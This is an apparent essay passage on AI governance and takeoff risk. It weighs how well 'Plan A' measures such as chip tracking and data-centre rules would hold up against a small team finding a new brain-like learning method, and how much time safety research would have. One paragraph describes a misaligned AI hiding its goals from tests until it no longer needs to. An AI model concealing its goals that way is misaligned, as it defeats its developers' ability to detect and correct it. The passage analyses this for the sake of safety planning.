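| Restricted release | An owner who tests the system and is willing to wait | Every group with the method would have to do the same |
| Threat of sabotage | Large data centres that rivals can watch and attack | Rivals would not know where to look |
| Tracking chips | Nearly all useful chips being in known places | A tiny untracked share would be too much |
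| Limits on research computing | A few companies with auditors inside | Most capable groups would have no auditor |
| Limits on publishing research | Control over what researchers tell each other | Could delay the discovery or its spread |
| Repaired software and offline systems | Years of work beforehand | Would still give some protection |

Plan A could even make Byrnes's scenario worse. It would require AI companies to publish their research, which should help safety researchers and expose dangerous practices but would also give everyone the new learning method if a company found it. The plan also holds back better algorithms while letting the number of chips grow, so a sudden breakthrough would have much more hardware to run on, as one commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out. This is Bostrom's overhang, although the plan's method of destroying new chips might remove some of it if governments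 acted quickly enough.

Another commenter, citing Byrnes, wanted governments to restrict the spread of new AI methods as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. Someone on the plan's side was open to this if there was enough political support, but warned that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Sharing the secret between governments would also be a problem. If the United States and China both knew how to build a superintelligence on a few chips, either could do so without the other noticing, and inspections would no longer be enough to sustain the deal.

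Byrnes thinks regulating the research itself is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing, since the research consists of people testing small models and putting their results online. He also worries that campaigns against language models may help the researchers who are trying to replace them. These researchers can say they also dislike language models and describe their own work as a safer alternative.

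Rules about large data centres could still help despite his objection. They would apply to *AI 2027* and to other versions in which a big company builds the AI first, and Greenblatt, for one, considers the basement version much less likely. One reply to the commenter who cited Byrnes estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, small groups will have trouble finding the new method while governments control the big machines. The rules could also delay the use of the new method in a large data centre by a company that had both. But *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a deal without trust becomes impossible once ordinary academic computers are enough to train a dangerous AI. It expects that to be decades away, while Byrnes expects it to be true from the start.

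### Safety work before the threshold

The warning signs also come mostly from large companies. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments reconsider their plans when, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or has automated more than half of AI research. These are sensible signs of danger from language models, but a small team's new learning method would not show either sign until it was nearly finished. Its early results might be freely available online but look like those in hundreds of other unimpressive papers.

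This matters because Plan A leaves the hardest safety research to expert-level AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers working alone, but that it might be if, in that time, they could produce a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. In Byrnes's scenario, AI might stay at the human level for only weeks, or a few months if a careful team held it back.

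Kokotajlo also explains why a few months would be too short even with expert-level help. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its goals until it no longer needed to. Testing the system and fixing whatever went wrong would not be enough, because the worst faults would not show up in the tests. Developers might have to stop several times and retrain the system in a different way, and each delay would use up part of their lead.

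If takeoff comes without warning, people have to finish the essential safety work before anyone builds the system. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. If Kokotajlo is right about how slowly humans would progress alone, 5 to 15 years may not be enough. Language models might speed up the work, but someone would have to start it while the new AI still looked like a remote possibility.

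Making a system safe is difficult before anyone knows how it works. Researchers can study how a brain-like AI might acquire its goals, but they cannot test their ideas on a system that does not exist. Learning more about how the brain works would help them, but it would also bring other people closer to building the AI. Byrnes hopes that attempts to work out how the cortex learns will keep failing until there is a much better plan.

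A finished safety method would then have to reach everyone who could build the system. If 10,000 groups could train one, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving out the method, about ten would probably leave it out. The first group to succeed might prevent this by using its AI to stop the others, but it would need a decisive strategic advantage.
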